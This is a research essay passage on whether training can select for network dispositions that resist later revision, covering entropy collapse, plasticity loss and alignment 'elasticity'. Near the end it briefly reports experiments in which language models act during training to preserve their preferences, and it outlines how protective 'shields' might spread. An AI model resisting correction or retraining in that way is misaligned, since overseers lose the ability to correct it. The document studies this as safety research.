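In these experiments, rates of change vary and a tuning program chooses between them, but no network passes its rate on to copies. The researcher also decides how far ahead the tuning program looks. As with digital organisms, the benefits of change come later than the harm, so if developers repeatedly chose which models to copy based on short trials, they might favour models that change little.

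### Why a likely behaviour changes slowly

Behaviours within a single network do not inherit separate mutation rates, but some are still much harder to revise than others, partly for simple arithmetical reasons.

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions with rewards r₁ and r₂. It gives each action a score, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits z₁ and z₂ into probabilities. The probability of the first action is

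p = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂).

*CE-GPPO* (2025) uses a standard simplification of policy-gradient training, in which each update changes an action's logit by the step size times the action's probability times its advantage. The advantage is the amount by which the action's reward exceeds the average. Here the average reward is pr₁ + (1 − p)r₂, so the advantage of the first action is (1 − p)(r₁ − r₂). With step size η, this gives

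change in z₁ = η × p(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₂).

The other logit moves equally far in the opposite direction.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99. Training therefore changes the logit of a behaviour about 25 times more slowly when its probability is 0.99 than when it is 0.5, whatever the behaviour is. The probability changes about 640 times more slowly, because a given change in the logit has less effect when p is close to 1.

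The table shows how long an inferior behaviour takes to fall to a probability of one half when its reward is lower by 1 and the step size is 0.1. The last column uses the replicator equation with the same step size.

| Starting probability | Updates under policy gradient | Updates under the replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 67 | 22 |
| 0.99 | about 540 | 46 |
| 0.999 | about 5,070 | 69 |

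Under the replicator equation, the odds of the better action grow by the same factor each round, however rare that action is. Policy gradient is slower when the better action is rare, because the learner seldom tries it and, when it does, the resulting change in the action's logit hardly raises a probability that is close to zero.

This protection depends only on how likely a behaviour is, so two behaviours with probability 0.99 are equally protected, and neither can outcompete the other by being harder to revise. The protection therefore does not make a behaviour self-shielding in the sense that matters for the reduction principle. It also slows further improvement as much as it slows damage.

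The protection also depends on the training method. If a trainer instead trains the model to imitate examples of the alternative, each logit moves in proportion to p, so a behaviour with p = 0.99 changes about twice as fast as one with p = 0.5.

The formula is only a rough guide for a large network because it assumes that training can change each logit separately. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes this as a common assumption, which researchers make because the exact calculation is intractable. Training that targets one behaviour may also change others, including some that the formula treats as nearly fixed.

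### The loss of exploration in language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement on mathematics or coding problems, where a program can check the answers. Models' output tends to become less varied during this training. Researchers measure variety by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and zero when it puts it all on one. With two options, entropy is 0.69 at equal probabilities and 0.06 at 99 to 1.

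Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that entropy dropped sharply early in training unless they intervened, and that performance then levelled off. According to a June 2025 summary of the paper, the experiments covered eleven models from four families. Entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training. By then the models had made 76% of their eventual performance gains.

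Cui and colleagues fitted the relation between test score R and entropy H with

R = −ae^H + b,

where a and b are constants estimated from the data. On this formula, the score can never exceed b − a, the value at which entropy runs out.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that entropy falls when the answers a model already prefers earn the most reward, and rises when unlikely answers do. Cui and colleagues found that the first case held for most of the training in their experiments, so they restricted updates for the few tokens (words or parts of words) that contributed most to the fall in entropy. *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the method in the documentation of the training library verl, reports that the better of two versions raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 45.8 to 52.2.

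Later in 2025, Jin, Gao and colleagues found that models can improve without losing entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, they kept a 7-billion-parameter model's entropy near its starting level throughout training. Its accuracy on competition problems still rose, and ended higher than that of a model whose entropy had collapsed.

Jin and colleagues also found that the collapse depended on clipping, a standard setting that limits how much one batch of data can change a token's probability. Under the usual limit of 20%, training stops raising a probability that started at 1% once it reaches 1.2%, while one that started at 90% can rise to 100%. The limit therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones. Raising the upper limit to 28% prevented the collapse.

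However, low entropy is not always a problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes some runs in which low entropy accompanied useful sharpening, and another in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated.

In all these cases, answers compete within a model and training selects for the more rewarding ones. An answer that spreads becomes harder to revise as a result, but no answer spreads because it is harder to revise than its rivals.

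#### Models that learn less after more training

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, come closer to what the reduction principle requires, because they compare versions of one model that respond differently to the same later training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a 3-billion-parameter coding model, to imitate worked solutions. They saved five versions, after between 1 and 5.8 passes through the solutions, and gave each the same reinforcement learning.

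| Passes through the worked solutions | Success on a single try before reinforcement learning | Peak success within ten tries during it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The version that scored highest before reinforcement learning did worst afterwards. The training method, GRPO, provides no learning signal on a question if all the sampled answers receive the same mark. With eight answers per question and a success rate of p, all eight are wrong with probability (1 − p)⁸, which exceeds one half when p is below 8.3%. In one series of runs, the most heavily trained version fell to a success rate of 2%, at which about 85% of its groups of eight answers would contain no correct answer. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a larger model from another family, started with success rates of 35% to 41% and showed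 no such reversal.

The differences between the Qwen versions persisted during reinforcement learning, as the least trained version went from having about 4 times the entropy of the most trained to having 12 times. Developers commonly choose the highest-scoring version for further training, which here would mean choosing the one least able to learn.

But this selection acts on the score. Low entropy accompanies a high score because the same extra training produces both, whereas a modifier spreads because it prevents harmful changes. The most heavily trained version was not well protected either. Its success rate fell sharply, so a model can be bad at learning something better and still lose what it had learned.

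### Noise that makes neurons alike

Networks usually learn from small random batches of examples, so every update contains some noise. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) showed how this noise can push a network into states that further updates cannot leave. For example, if two neurons in the same layer have identical connections, they receive the same updates and stay identical. In many networks, a neuron whose connections are all zero also stays that way.

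Near such a state, the noise is proportional to the distance from it, so each step multiplies that distance by a random factor. A typical network moves closer if the average logarithm of the factor is negative, even if the average factor is above 1. Suppose the factor is 1.5 half the time and 0.6 the other half. The average factor is 1.05, but one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.9, so a typical network moves closer. The average logarithm also determines the outcome for a shield that sometimes fails.

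In the continuous version that Chen and colleagues analysed, the noise draws the network in if

μ < ζ²/2,

where μ is the average growth rate of the distance and ζ is the strength of the noise. This can happen even where moving away would reduce the training error. They found large clusters of nearly identical neurons in two standard image-recognition networks, and higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct ones. The resulting simplicity often helped the networks with new images.

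*Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) builds on this analysis and also attributes the trap to the noise fading near these states. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, describe a related trap, in which long training on one task stops a network from learning the next.

The network has only two neurons. The first task makes them more alike, and the second rewards making them different. Only examples that activate one neuron but not the other can drive the two apart. If the angle between the neurons' weights is δ, such examples have probability δ/π. Weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks all weights, makes the angle shrink exponentially during the first task.

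In one simulation, the first task lasted 400,000 updates, enough to shrink the angle by a factor of about 500 million. An idealised learner trained on all possible examples at every step would still have separated the neurons after about 34,000 further updates. Four ordinary runs with batches of 16 contained no useful examples and made no progress. If the angle started at about one radian, the formula of Zhao and colleagues gives an average of only about 0.0002 useful examples across all later batches combined.

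Of all the results on trained networks, this result is the closest to self-shielding. Because the neurons are similar, anything is unlikely to separate them, and further training makes them more similar. But this is a single network following a single path, with no copies that have different degrees of protection, so the shield cannot spread by selection. If developers copied many such networks, this process could supply shields for selection to act on.

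### Loss of plasticity

A network that has trained for a long time may become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) documented this by training networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

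The networks kept learning when the researchers reset a tiny fraction of little-used neurons to random values at each step. This method gives heavily used neurons a lower revision rate, but it applies the same rule to every neuron, and no neuron passes on stronger protection from resets than other neurons have.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The models trained on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. At intervals, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese, a ninth language, and measured how quickly it learned.

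All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, though the effect was fairly small. It began later in larger models, after about

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

turns, where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of the languages, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. The researchers measured inactive neurons, large weights and abnormal patterns of attention, but none of these fully explained the loss.

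Losing plasticity does not reliably protect a network's existing behaviour. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk on a surface that never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. The network had lost both its ability to learn and its skill at walking. A copy of such a network would inherit its poor plasticity, but neither study selected among copies by their plasticity.

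### Rebound and foresight

Language models can also return to earlier behaviour after training has changed it. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) describes two tendencies under the name "elasticity". Models tend to keep the behaviour they learned in pretraining, their long first stage of training on text, and the more deeply later training changes them, the faster they go back when that training is reversed. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) repeats the proposed explanation, that pretraining uses vastly more data than later training.

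This resistance is passive, because the old behaviour's advantage comes from the amount of data supporting it and doesn't involve competition between more and less revisable versions. The rebound is the opposite of what a self-shielding disposition would produce, since deeper training in the new behaviour makes that behaviour less secure.

Experiments have also found that some language models, when they have information about how training would change their preferences, act during training in ways that help preserve those preferences. This takes foresight. The model must represent the coming change and have some way to influence it, but it could succeed on the first attempt, whereas selection of a modifier requires rival variants and many rounds of copying. An experimenter could distinguish foresight from selection by removing all information about the training. Resistance that depends on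 foresight should then disappear, while protection that had spread by selection should still work.

### An experiment that would test the principle

No study appears to have tested the reduction principle in a trained network. Such a test would need a population of networks that differ in how easily training removes a disposition and that pass on this difference when copied. The population would also need to have had time to settle.

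A researcher could start with 1,000 copies of a small language model that manages files, some of which ask before deleting a file. Copies that ask receive a score of 1. The others receive 0.8 because they sometimes delete something a user needs. The researcher draws the next 1,000 copies at random in proportion to these scores. Each copy then goes through a stage of unrelated training, adjusted so that it removes the habit of asking from one in ten of the copies that have it and never restores it. This is the model of mutation-selection balance with u = 0.1 and s = 0.2. The population should settle with half of the copies asking and a mean score of 0.90.

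The researcher would then replace 20 of the copies that ask with copies that also have a shield. If the habit is stored in a small set of added weights, for example, the shield might lower the learning rate of those weights during the unrelated training. The shield must not affect the score directly, so copies that ask should perform equally well with or without it.

The theory predicts the following growth factors:

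| New variant | Predicted growth factor |
|---|---|
| Separate shield that cuts the revision rate to 0.02 | 0.98/0.90 = 1.089 |
| Separate modifier that raises the revision rate to 0.15 | 0.85/0.90 = 0.944 |
| Self-shielding habit with a score of 0.95 that loses 1% of its copies | (0.95 × 0.99)/0.90 = 1.045 |
| Self-shielding habit with a score of 0.88 that loses 1% of its copies | (0.88 × 0.99)/0.90 = 0.968 |

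In the first case, copies that ask and have the shield should take about 37 rounds to become as common as those that ask without it. The shield would disappear by chance in about 3% of runs, so the researcher would need to repeat the experiment several times.

For the last two rows, the shield must disappear whenever training removes the habit. These rows test the mean-fitness criterion, under which a self-shielding habit that scores 0.95 should displace the habit of asking, which scores 1 but loses a tenth of its copies each round. If the self-shielding habit doesn't spread, either the theory is incomplete or the network doesn't meet the theory's assumptions. The researcher should also count how many copies acquire the self-shielding habit through training, since a steady inflow could make it common without any selection.

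Three changes to the design would help identify the cause. If all copies received the same score, there would be no load, and a separate shield should have no advantage or disadvantage. If the researcher shuffled the shields among the copies after each stage of unrelated training, the shields would no longer stay with the habits they had preserved, and their advantage should disappear. If the researcher kept introducing tasks that reward new habits, a shield that also blocked those habits should do worse, and might lose.

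Even if such an experiment succeeded, it would not show whether ordinary development produces and selects dispositions that lower their own rate of revision. To study that, a researcher could save many versions of a model, train several copies of each to drop the same habit, and record how long the habit lasts. If some versions consistently keep it longer, and so do models produced by training those versions further, then differences in revision rate are heritable.

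The researcher could then continue some lines from the highest-scoring versions and others from versions chosen at random, with equal amounts of training. Greater resistance in the first group would not be enough to show that the reduction principle applies, because, as with the overtrained coding models, resistance might simply accompany a high score. To settle the question, the researcher would compare versions with equal scores and the same initial probability of the habit. The initial probabilities must match because reinforcement learning revises likely behaviours slowly in any case. The principle would apply if the more resistant of these versions left more descendants because later training damaged them less.
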